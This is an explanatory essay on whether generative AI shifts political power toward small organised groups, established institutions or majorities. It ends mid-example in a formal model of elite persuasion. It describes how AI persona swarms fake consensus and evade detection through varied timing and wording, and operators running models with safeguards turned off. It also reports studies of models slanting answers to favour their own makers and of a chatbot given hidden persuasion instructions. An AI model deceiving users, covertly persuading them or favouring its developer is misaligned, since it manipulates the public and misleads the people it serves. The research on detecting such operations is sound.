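# Does generative AI favor small organized groups over numerical majorities in political contests?

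## Why small groups often beat larger ones, and what AI makes cheaper

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Political campaigns have always hired people to do that kind of work, including speechwriters, organizers, researchers and sometimes paid supporters. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get much of it done for very little money.

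It is unclear who gains from this. It could be small organized groups, such as industry coalitions, covert networks or committed activist cells, whose members are few enough to coordinate directly and each have a large stake in the outcome. It could also be the numerical majority, the larger number of people a decision affects. They are usually scattered, each have little at stake, and have hardly any contact with one another. Established institutions such as governments, large parties and big companies might gain more than either. Or everyone might adopt the same tools, leaving nobody ahead.

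Generative AI makes campaigning cheaper for both small organized groups and large scattered ones, so it isn't obvious which it favors. A trade association that could already pay for a lobbying campaign can now afford a bigger one, while a scattered public that could never afford a campaign might now manage its first. Which change matters more depends on what was holding each side back, and lack of money was only part of that.

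### Olson's argument

The standard account of the rest comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organize to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists of the time had assumed that they would, much as one person pursues a private interest.

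A tariff, a tax cut or the repeal of a regulation is a public good for the people who want it, because once one of them has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. A producer who gave nothing to the lobby sells behind the same tariff as one who paid for it. Each producer therefore does better by letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. The collective action problem is that the campaign never starts if enough members reason this way.

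Olson identified an exception in groups where at least one member would gain by paying the entire cost of the goal alone. This happens when F × V > C, where V is the goal's total value to the group, F is that member's fraction of the value, and C is the cost. Olson called such a group "privileged" and expected it to get what it wants. At the other extreme, a "latent" group is so large that no one notices whether any given member contributes. In groups between these extremes, nobody would pay alone but everybody can see who is shirking, and the group may or may not achieve its goal.

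As a group grows, both sides of that inequality shift against it. Each member's fraction shrinks, and it becomes less likely that a few members have enough at stake to cover the cost themselves. The cost also rises, because someone has to find the members, negotiate who pays what, and staff the resulting organization.

Olson argued that when one member of a large organization stops paying dues, nobody else's burden grows noticeably, so nobody else has a reason to quit. A sensible member therefore has no reason to keep paying for fear of setting a bad example. Olson also pointed to taxes, since no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to draw on.

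Large groups do organize. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they contribute. Compulsory union membership is one example. On his account, people joined the big lobbies of the 1960s for reasons other than the lobbies' victories in the legislature, and the lobbies' political power was a by-product.

Some of Olson's evidence is thin. For instance, he cites a study of a large bank in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This suggests that small groups are better at taking action, but it is little evidence that they beat large ones. Olson also conceded that his theory was not much use for religious, philanthropic and communal groups, where people act for reasons other than their own gain. That limits how well it applies to politics, where many people act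 on their beliefs. Later theorists also found conditions under which larger groups do better.

### Ten firms and ten million consumers

Suppose a proposed rule would give 10 firms $10 million each and cost 10 million consumers $20 each. The firms would gain $100 million in total and the consumers would lose $200 million. Suppose also that a serious campaign for or against the rule costs $1 million.

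Any one of the ten firms would pay for the $1 million campaign alone, because it would gain $10 million. The firms may argue over who pays, and each may hope that another will, but all ten would rather pay than lose. No consumer would pay $1 million for a campaign, because winning would save them only $20.

If the consumers split the cost evenly, each would pay ten cents to save $20. But one consumer's ten cents will not decide whether the campaign happens, and those who don't contribute will get the same saving as those who do. Collecting ten cents from each of ten million strangers would also probably cost more than ten cents per person.

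If AI cuts the cost of a campaign by 90%, from $1 million to $100,000, a firm acting alone nets $9.9 million instead of $9 million, but it would have funded the campaign at either price. A consumer acting alone still loses almost $100,000. Funding the campaign would be worthwhile for a single consumer only if it cost less than $20, which is less than one fifty-thousandth of the original price.

Olson considered, in a footnote, a benefit so cheap that any member of a huge group would buy it for everyone. Olson called the case empirically trivial and added that even then the group would get far less than it wanted, since the buyer has no reason to spend more than the benefit is worth to them personally. The case now looks less trivial for some things. A letter to a regulator costs almost nothing when software drafts it, though a campaign that changes the regulator's mind is not nearly so cheap.

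Long before the price of a campaign falls to $20, though, it becomes low enough for unusually affected consumers to act. A wholesaler who buys the product in bulk and stands to lose $150,000 would not fund a $1 million campaign but would gain from funding a $100,000 one. Olson noted that groups whose members have very unequal stakes are more likely to get their collective good, and cheaper campaigns make that inequality more important. A price cut can therefore matter to the majority without changing the typical member's incentives.

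### Where the contest takes place

The firms' advantage is weaker in elections. Ten firms have few votes between them, so their spending helps them only if it wins other people's votes. But an election covers hundreds of issues, and a loss of $20 rarely decides how anyone votes.

Lobbying depends on money, expertise and officials' time rather than on the number of supporters, and the firms have all three while the consumers mostly lack them. Rulemaking, in which government agencies write detailed regulations, often includes a period for public comment. In the United States, the agency is supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count the comments, but a large number on one side still gives an appearance of support, which is easier to manufacture than votes.

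Street protest depends on attention. A crowd draws cameras, and officials can take its size as a sign of how strongly people feel, because each person in it gave up an afternoon or risked arrest. Software can help organizers increase turnout, but it can't replace the people who attend.

A tool that helps small groups in one of these arenas may therefore not help them in another. For example, a thousand convincing fake citizens could greatly influence an agency that reads public comments without affecting the vote count in an election.

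### The four tasks that AI makes cheaper

Olson's description of a lobbying campaign still applies. Such a campaign needed public relations experts to work on the newspapers, some advertising, and professional organizers to stage "spontaneous grass roots" meetings and get people to write to Congress. The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, spent over $4.6 million in 1947 alone. Generative AI lowers the cost of most items on Olson's list, which can be grouped into four tasks.

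*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 paper by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reviewed early experiments on whether AI can persuade people, meaning change what they believe or how they intend to act. Messages written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4 percent. Studies disagreed on whether AI wrote more persuasively than people did. The reviewers judged that the models' main contribution at the time was producing persuasive text of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply. They also expected that models able to hold a conversation could take over canvassing and reach far more voters than volunteers could. Today's models are much more capable than the ones tested, so these numbers are best treated as a starting point.

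Organizing means finding supporters, getting them to agree, dividing up the work and keeping them at it. Olson thought this took more time and money as a group grew, so large groups have the most to save. AI may even make it easier to reach agreement. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a language model read participants' private opinions and drafted statements meant to win everyone's endorsement. Participants preferred these to statements written by humans, and their views moved closer together. But easier organizing doesn't remove the temptation to free ride, since a member whom software has found, briefed and reminded can still leave the work to others.

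Running fake accounts means operating online personas that pose as unconnected citizens. It is a form of astroturfing, which means disguising an organized campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. It is also an influence operation when it hides who is behind a coordinated attempt to sway politics. The aim is often synthetic consensus, a false impression that many people hold a view. Of the four tasks, this one most obviously favors small groups, because a majority already has the numbers that fake accounts simulate. The accounts may still fail to reach people or fool them.

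Intelligence work means collecting and sorting information about opponents, officials and voters. It includes reading filings, tracking statements, and working out who can be influenced and how. By the time of the 2024 review, language models could already infer a person's political preferences from a single tweet. The same skills would help a company profile its critics or a volunteer group search the company's disclosures.

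### How much power small groups had before generative AI

How much AI can help organized groups depends partly on how much influence they already have. The best-known attempt to measure that influence on American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They also included the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

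The preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. When one model included all three, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for elites and interest groups remained high, at 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that elites and organized business had substantial independent influence and that average citizens had little or none. Several newspapers called this oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page did not use to describe their finding.

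Critics have weakened the finding about income the most. Support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlates at 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error, which makes it very hard to tell which group's wishes policy follows. Bashir (2015) built artificial data with the same properties and gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites. The original method still produced an estimate of essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens disputed the simulation in a published response.

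*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) counted how often the rich and the middle class got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did better at getting new policies passed. Government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich favored and 26 percent of those that only the middle class favored. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer 2019) studied 49 US Senate votes and also concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

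But getting the policy you want is different from having influence over it, and much of the dispute is about that difference. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people can get what they want because someone more powerful happens to want it too. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns accepted that such coincidence can be worrying but disagreed about its extent and implications. Whoever is right about the data, Gilens's distinction seems logically right to me, because a majority that wins only with a powerful ally's support can lose as soon as that ally changes sides.

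The newest reanalysis challenges another of Gilens's methods, which looked only at policies where two income groups' support differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that this filter creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of a dataset vanishes or reverses when the parts are pooled. Both among policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did and among those that the poor liked more, higher support among the poor went with a better chance of adoption. But the policies that the poor liked more than the affluent did passed less often overall, and they also generally had higher support among the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore flattens the upward trends, which looks like indifference to the poor.

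Enns did not conclude that government responds equally to all incomes, because further simulations showed that the data cannot establish this. Even if policy followed only one income group, the corrected method would attribute influence to both. The data also reveal little about the very rich, since a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, make together.

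The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."*, pressed Enns on whether the political conclusion changes much, since most people take "rich people rule" as a relative claim. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply near the top of the income scale. Gelman granted that voters without wealth also have influence, and cited the New York mayoral election that Andrew Cuomo lost despite rich backers.

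For small organized groups, the more useful comparison is between interest groups and the public as a whole, whose views barely correlate. Enns found that both predict policy. With every measure on the same scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups such as unions and the National Rifle Association. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. These associations do not prove cause, but if the estimates are roughly right, a few dozen organizations had far less than total control but about as much influence as the entire American public.

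The evidence that business groups have more influence than mass-based groups is weaker. Bashir pointed out that Gilens and Page found roughly equal influence per group once they adjusted for the number of groups on each side. Business came out ahead overall because the list had more business groups, some of which Gilens and Page had added. But Olson's theory would predict that business lobbies outnumber mass-based ones, so the imbalance may be partly real.

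All these figures probably leave out the contests where small groups do best, because pollsters ask about prominent issues. A rule that costs each consumer $20 would seldom appear in a survey.

### What would count as a shift in power

Power in a contest is relative. Suppose industry coalitions would win 70 percent of their fights with consumers without AI. If they still win 70 percent once both sides have AI, power has not shifted, even if each side sends ten times as many letters. A rise to 80 percent would mean power had shifted toward the small group, and a fall to 60 percent would mean it had shifted toward the majority. However, nobody can directly observe what the win rate would have been without AI.

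Much of the evidence people offer does not show that AI favors small groups. A winning campaign that used AI might have won without it. Removing ten thousand fake accounts from a platform shows that someone made them, but not whether they changed anything. An experiment in which an AI message moves opinion shows what one side could do if the other stayed silent. Better evidence would come from similar contests where only some of the participants had AI tools, or from experiments that let both sides use them. Either kind of study would measure success by votes or the final text of a rule.

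The older American data are of limited use as a baseline. They end in 2002, two decades before ChatGPT, and any change since then could have many other causes, such as social media. The Gilens and Page model also explained less than 10 percent of the variation in policy outcomes, so a modest effect of AI could easily go undetected among the other factors that decide whether a policy passes.

Win rates can also mislead because AI may change which fights take place. If cheap tools let the ten million consumers mount a challenge they would once have skipped, and they lose, the majority has one more recorded defeat. Before, the firms would have won without a fight, and nobody would have counted it.

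## The case that small coordinated groups gain

Political campaigns used to need many people to write letters, knock on doors, staff phones and argue in online forums, so a cause with few supporters had to hire strangers or do without. If software can do that work, a small group no longer has to recruit for it. It also keeps its old advantages over a crowd, since a handful of people can agree on a plan in an afternoon, keep it secret and change it the next day.

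Suppose five activists want to run 1,000 online personas that each need ten minutes of attention a day. That is about 167 hours of work daily, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The activists would have to find these people, pay or persuade them, and trust them to keep quiet. If each person had an independent 2 percent chance of talking within a year, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent for the original five and 41 percent for all 26. Using software to run the personas would therefore reduce the risk of a leak as well as save wages.

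Rich small groups gain less from this than poor ones. The ten firms in the earlier example could easily have paid 21 people, but a committed group with no money could not. If the argument is right, the biggest change should come from groups that used to lack staff rather than from industry lobbies.

### Doing without other people's cooperation

80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on using their careers to tackle major global problems, makes a broader version of the argument in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone running something that large has to convince workers that it is good, or at least acceptable, because those who object can quit, strike or leak. Replacing workers with AI would remove that check. In the extreme case, a military coup, a small group that controlled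 enough automated weapons would not need soldiers' cooperation.

This is a forecast about systems well beyond what campaigns use today, and 80,000 Hours calls several of the routes it describes speculative. It also gives reasons why power might stay spread out, including that competition between AI companies could keep giving everyone access to better models, and that today's voters and journalists would resist losing their influence. The groups it worries about most are the few companies and governments with the best AI, which are already established institutions.

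In ordinary politics, unpopular causes have always struggled to find volunteers, but this matters less once software can do the volunteers' work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this. It describes operations that the company caught using its Claude models. Individual staff at Russian state media used Claude to produce what would normally take a team of trained editors. But a Russian operation in the Central African Republic still had employees to manage, and it reached its audience through a local radio station. It used Claude to draft employment contracts, score its staff's articles and recommend whom to fire.

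### What separates a swarm from older bots

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a small group might replace a crowd. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. The paper, a policy article in *Science*, draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment.

Older botnets, or networks of automated accounts, mostly repeat messages on a schedule so that a platform's ranking software will treat them as popular. Human-run operations can be subtler, but they are slow and expensive. During the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think these results illustrate limits that AI could remove, though they do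 not attribute them entirely to technical shortcomings, since the agency also wanted to spread distrust.

They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out tasks, with five properties:

- The agents keep persistent identities and memories.
- They pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
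- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Such a swarm would begin by mapping who talks to whom on a platform, which communities matter and what their members believe. Personas would then join those communities with realistic photos, local slang and irregular posting times. The irregular timing would make them harder to catch, because detectors usually look for accounts that behave too much alike. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay by Marcus, one of the paper's authors, describes personas that build credibility over time before they try to persuade anyone. Once established, they would test different versions of a message, spread whichever worked best, and continue around the clock for as long as the operator wanted.

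Only parts of this sequence have experimental support. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, and participants in one study rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. Other research found that a propaganda outlet could use AI to publish more without losing credibility. These results concern persuasion and writing quality, and don't show that a swarm can join a real community, earn its trust and change its mind. The paper's more dramatic possibilities, such as millions of small message tests or a gradual change in a community's language and identity, are forecasts and are mostly worded as such.

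### Synthetic consensus

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about synthetic consensus. A swarm could plant the same claim in several unconnected communities and have its personas like and repeat it. Someone who saw the claim in three places would reasonably assume that three different groups had arrived at it. The researchers argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so the claim doesn't need a good argument behind it.

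This could work even on careful people. If each person independently has a 60 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, an undecided listener who hears ten people agree should put the odds that they are right at about 58 to 1, because each voice multiplies the odds by 1.5. If one operator controls all ten voices, they contain at most one person's judgment, and the odds should be no better than 1.5 to 1. A listener who doesn't know about the operator will still arrive at 58 to 1, reasoning correctly from the false premise that the voices are independent.

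A scattered majority is especially vulnerable to this, because many of its members judge how common their view is by what they see online. If they wrongly conclude that they are outnumbered, they may not bother to organize. They might also repeat the false claim, which would then have some real people behind it.

A swarm could also silence real people. The paper describes thousands of personas harassing a politician, journalist or whistleblower with abuse that looks spontaneous. The target might leave public life before investigators could tell the campaign was artificial.

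There is still little evidence for the full mechanism. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded which agents saw which messages and how their beliefs changed. The simulation can help researchers test detection methods, but the agents' beliefs were variables in a program Schroeder had configured, so it cannot show how much a real population's beliefs would change.

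### What operators have done so far

A follow-up with the same lead author, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It sorts AI-assisted campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a network of distinct AI personas.
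3. Agents adjust messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

The follow-up describes the fourth level as speculative. It predicts that teams of people and AI will come first, with the people supplying judgment, local knowledge and trusted accounts, and the AI supplying volume.

Some operators may already have reached a crude form of the third level. In September 2026 The New York Times reported on campaigns from Iran, China and two Israeli companies (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). Unnamed US officials and security researchers said that hundreds of agents opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated their messages with minimal human involvement. The operators used freely available Chinese models, usually with the safeguards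 turned off.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. The story is good evidence that software can now do most of the labor, but it offers no evidence that any of these campaigns changed what people believed.

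Anthropic found less autonomous operations run by commercial firms. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake local news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and its political slant changed depending on who the customer appeared to be. Running fake newsrooms on six continents would once have required a large staff. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, though Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the network could build an audience.

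### The proposed defenses

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor live traffic for coordination that is unlikely to occur by chance, with public audits of the results. No one would have to rule on what is true. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from suspected swarms. Cryptographic credentials could let people prove that they are human without revealing their names, and an international network of researchers, the "AI Influence Observatory", would share evidence of attacks.

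The paper argues that platforms are unlikely to do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. It suggests penalties such as removing uncooperative platforms from app stores and advertising markets. It also proposes denying revenue to content that swarms spread, to shrink the market for manipulation. Its riskiest proposal is to answer manipulation with clearly labeled AI agents, which a government could turn against its critics.

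These proposals still need testing, and some could hurt the majority they are meant to protect. Genuine grassroots movements also post in sudden, coordinated bursts, so a strict detector might silence a real movement while missing a swarm that spaced out its posts. The paper also predicts that attackers will train swarms to imitate real movements. Identity checks could exclude real people too, since millions of people online have no official identification and some dissidents need to stay anonymous.

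### Can fake supporters pass for real ones?

The argument that small groups gain depends on people mistaking software for citizens. So far, investigators have caught operators making basic mistakes. LKM's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes, and a shared deployment linked all of the sites to one account. Using a company's AI model also weakens the secrecy small groups are supposed to have, because the company may notice what they are doing.

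Proponents can reply that investigators mostly catch careless operators. Better personas would vary their wording and timing, and no AI company monitors an operator who runs an open model on private hardware. This is plausible but hard to test, because outside observers could not tell whether a perfectly hidden swarm of personas existed.

Language is another obstacle, because models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, which makes fake locals easier to spot. Schroeder and colleagues respond in their Africa-focused paper that automated moderation and fact-checking also work less well in these languages, and that operators can hire local people to fill the gaps. But hiring people partly undermines the claim about labor, since the small group again needs others it can trust.

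### Is reach cheap too?

AI makes posts easy to produce, but they have no effect unless people read them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. In Anthropic's cases, the largest real audiences came through state broadcasters, which small groups do not own.

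One reply is that a swarm doesn't need a mass audience. A few hundred well-placed personas might influence a closed online group, or a reporter who uses social media to gauge public opinion. In countries where few people are online, internet users include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape what everyone else hears.

Operators may also be able to reach people through other companies' AI. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Operators need no followers to spread a claim this way, and users hear it from a source many of them trust. One incident does not establish how often this works or how many people saw the answers.

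### Will opponents fall behind?

Small groups may gain nothing if everyone adopts the same tools at the same speed. Proponents expect small groups to adopt them first, since five people can start using a new tool in a day while a union or a large charity has to consult members and lawyers. Even a short delay can matter, because a comment period or the final weeks of an election may be over before the larger side catches up.

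Schroeder and colleagues also argue that well-meaning swarms couldn't simply cancel out malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, which manipulators use freely, and because well-meaning groups will not impersonate or deceive people. Openly labeled AI tools could still help ordinary people take part, for example by overcoming a language barrier or a lack of time.

This reply is a weaker defense of the small-group view than it seems, because it shows an advantage for dishonest groups over honest ones, whatever their size. Small groups have more reason to fake their numbers, but large parties and governments can deceive people too, and the paper lists domestic political elites among the most prolific sources of manipulation.

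Anyone with money can also hire the small firms that run these networks. Anthropic traced one platform to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. One request on it was for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. This does not show that the prime minister ordered the views, but they would have helped someone already in power.

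## The case that established institutions gain

The argument that established institutions gain is that AI mostly enlarges advantages they already have. The firms that run fake accounts will work for anyone who pays, and established institutions can pay the most. Governments, large parties and big companies also have advertising budgets, voter records and television channels, which a cheap model can't supply.

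Established institutions could gain in three ways. Wealthy institutions could buy better models, data and distribution than anyone else. The companies that build AI could decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. Or governments and large parties could change public opinion so that a majority comes to support what those governments and parties already wanted.

### Wealth and political power

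Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power until little more than the appearance of democracy remained. Their argument starts with economic inequality. Scholars widely agree that information technology increased inequality in the late 20th century, and many expect AI to do the same. Recent studies also find that inequality strongly predicts democratic decline, even in old democracies.

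According to Jackson and Woolley, capital owners have tolerated demands for redistribution partly because they need educated workers, who can bargain and join unions. Owners who believed that AI could replace those workers would have less reason to accept those demands. This resembles the 80,000 Hours argument about soldiers and staff, but here the winners are technology billionaires.

Olson's argument also suggests that concentrated ownership is a worry, because it makes one producer more likely to pay for a campaign alone. An owner with 60 percent of an industry has much less need to persuade other producers to contribute than an owner with 5 percent does.

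Jackson and Woolley place the risks years or decades away and insist that policymakers can still prevent them. The studies of inequality don't show that AI campaign tools will produce the same result. Jackson and Woolley also think the 2024 elections supported earlier doubts that cheap content would help propagandists much, since the internet was already full of it.

### What money still buys

If content is cheap to produce and attention is scarce, money should matter most for reaching people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a political chatbot and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which running the model accounted for about five cents, so a free model would have saved little more than 1 percent.

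If chatbot conversations worked as well as they did in the survey experiments, each additional supporter would cost $74, or as little as $48 with other ways of recruiting people, compared with an estimated $100 for video ads. Even this modest saving is doubtful, because the comparison depends on ads losing 99 percent of their effect outside a survey and chatbots losing none.

Finding enough people to talk to was harder. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing 130 million American adults an ad offering $1 for a conversation would produce about 57,000 votes. At the rate per viewer in their trial, this would cost over $4 million. A national party could raise this much, but five activists probably could not.

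Paying for a better model may matter less, because a small group can usually rent the same commercial model as a large one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from four developers and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. These differences would matter more if developers reserved their best systems for governments or their biggest customers.

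Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that large companies, campaigns and states might be best placed to use the most capable systems, and could replace the professional persuaders they now employ. They add that cheap, widely available persuasion might also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The costs in the Meta trial suggest that small groups would catch up in writing and conversation but remain behind in advertising.

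Large campaigns may also have better data. Jackson and Woolley expect AI to help campaigns analyze voter data and target narrower groups, such as undecided voters. However, research on such targeting has generally found modest effects, so better data may be less of an advantage than it appears.

### The companies that supply the models

Suppose a company and its critics rent the same model at the same price. The model's developer can still favor one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power even if all its users were equal.

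Jackson and Woolley make a related point about news. Social media companies decide which posts people see, but users write most of them. A chatbot generates its own answers, which depend on its training and on company instructions that users may never see. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has answered unrelated questions with conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Chinese model DeepSeek has refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

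A slight bias may be harder to notice than those cases were. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and tested whether each company's models were more lenient toward their own maker than toward the others. They found strong evidence of this for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

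The bias was moderate. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favoring their own maker and condemning everyone else. DeepSeek gave one of the most lopsided answers when a user asked whether an accusation by OpenAI was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The answer was no, and it included the point that OpenAI faced lawsuits of its own. Finke and Casper could not tell whether any company had intended the bias, and they did not measure whether such answers change users' minds.

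A field experiment gives some reason to doubt that established institutions would gain from covert AI persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade its users. The effect may have been small because people rarely have conversations in which persuasion could happen. The researchers had also kept the instructions restrained to avoid arousing suspicion. A developer could slant answers on many topics at once, but outside auditors would then have more chances to detect the slant.

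Developers can also lose influence if users discover a chatbot's slant. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, and warning people that it was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Developers therefore face a trade-off, since a subtle slant may have very little effect and an obvious one may lose them users' trust.

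A developer can influence a political contest without changing any user's mind, by having its model refuse to help one side. If the model declined to draft letters against a tariff, consumers who opposed the tariff would lose cheap help with writing, even if they knew why it declined. They could switch to another model, so this power depends on how many good alternatives exist and whether their developers have similar interests. Governments can also pressure developers, which could let a ruling party use a company's influence.

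Governments can influence models they neither own nor regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open Chinese-language training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in over 3.1 million documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Matching documents made up 1.64 percent of the dataset, but 3 to 24 percent of the documents mentioning various political leaders and institutions.

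To test whether such text matters, Waight and colleagues further trained a small open model on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, they also found that commercial models portrayed governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but it fits the training result.

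State media may influence AI models more in smaller languages because there is less other text to learn from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues think most of this influence has so far been unintentional. A small group that tried to plant its own text would struggle to match the output of a national media system that other websites copy.

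### A model of an elite that can change opinion

Many decisions still need public support. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what a governing elite would do if AI made that support easier to obtain. The elite in the paper's mathematical model could be trying to enrich its members or to win support for a policy that would benefit everyone.

The public chooses between policy 0 and policy 1. Policy 1 wins if more than half support it, and the elite can choose the policy if support is exactly one half. The elite gains H when it gets the policy it wants, but its preference may change between periods as circumstances change. Shifting support by x costs c(x), and each additional point costs more than the last because a small group is easier to persuade than a whole society.

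In the final period, an elite that already has a majority does nothing. An elite without one either gives up or moves support to exactly one half, since going further would cost more and gain nothing. The largest shift worth paying for is the Δ at which c(Δ) = H.

Suppose c(x) = kx² and H = 1. If k = 100, then Δ = 0.1, so the elite can win if its initial support is above 40 percent. Starting from 42 percent, an 8-point shift costs 100 × 0.08² = 0.64 and leaves a net gain of 0.36. Starting from 35 percent, a 15-point shift would cost 2.25, so the elite gives up and the majority wins.

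If AI cuts k to 25, Δ rises to 0.2 and the elite can win from any support above 30 percent. The 15-point shift now costs only 0.56, so a public that opposed the policy by 65 to 35 loses. The cost of persuasion has to fall to a quarter of its earlier level for the elite's range to double. Once k falls below 4, the elite can win even if it starts with no supporters.

### Why a lone elite would divide the public

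An elite that expects to govern again must also consider what it may want later. Suppose 65 percent of the public supports policy 1, which the elite wants today, and k = 25. Suppose also that the elite is equally likely to want either policy next period and values future gains as much as present ones.

Doing nothing costs the elite nothing today. But there is an even chance that it will want policy 0 next time and have to spend 0.56 to lower support for policy 1 to 50 percent, for an expected cost of 0.28. If it spends 0.06 now to lower support to 60 percent, the later shift would cost only 0.25. The expected total falls to 0.19, so the elite spends the 0.06 to weaken a majority that currently agrees with it.

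At the earlier persuasion cost of k = 100, this elite would leave the 65 percent majority alone, because weakening it would cost more than the elite would gain. Kunievsky proves that the same incentive, which Kunievsky calls a "polarization pull", holds over an unlimited number of periods. A lone elite never gains by moving opinion further from an even split, and when persuasion costs fall, its moves toward an even split get larger or stay the same size.

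Polarization here means that people are evenly divided, not that they dislike each other. An even split helps the elite because a small push in either direction decides the outcome. A large majority is harder to overrule, so this kind of elite has a reason to stop large majorities from lasting.

### How a rival changes the incentive

If two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies, an evenly split public is risky for whichever elite governs first, because its rival can flip the result with little effort. The first elite may do better by moving support to a distance Δ from one half, where overturning the majority would use up everything the rival stood to gain. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

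For example, suppose that 55 percent support policy 1. The first elite wants that policy now and has an 80 percent chance of wanting it next period, when its rival will be in charge. If it leaves opinion alone, it gains 1 today and nothing later, because the rival can always get its own way. If it locks in the majority, it gains another 0.8 on average but has to pay for the shift in opinion.

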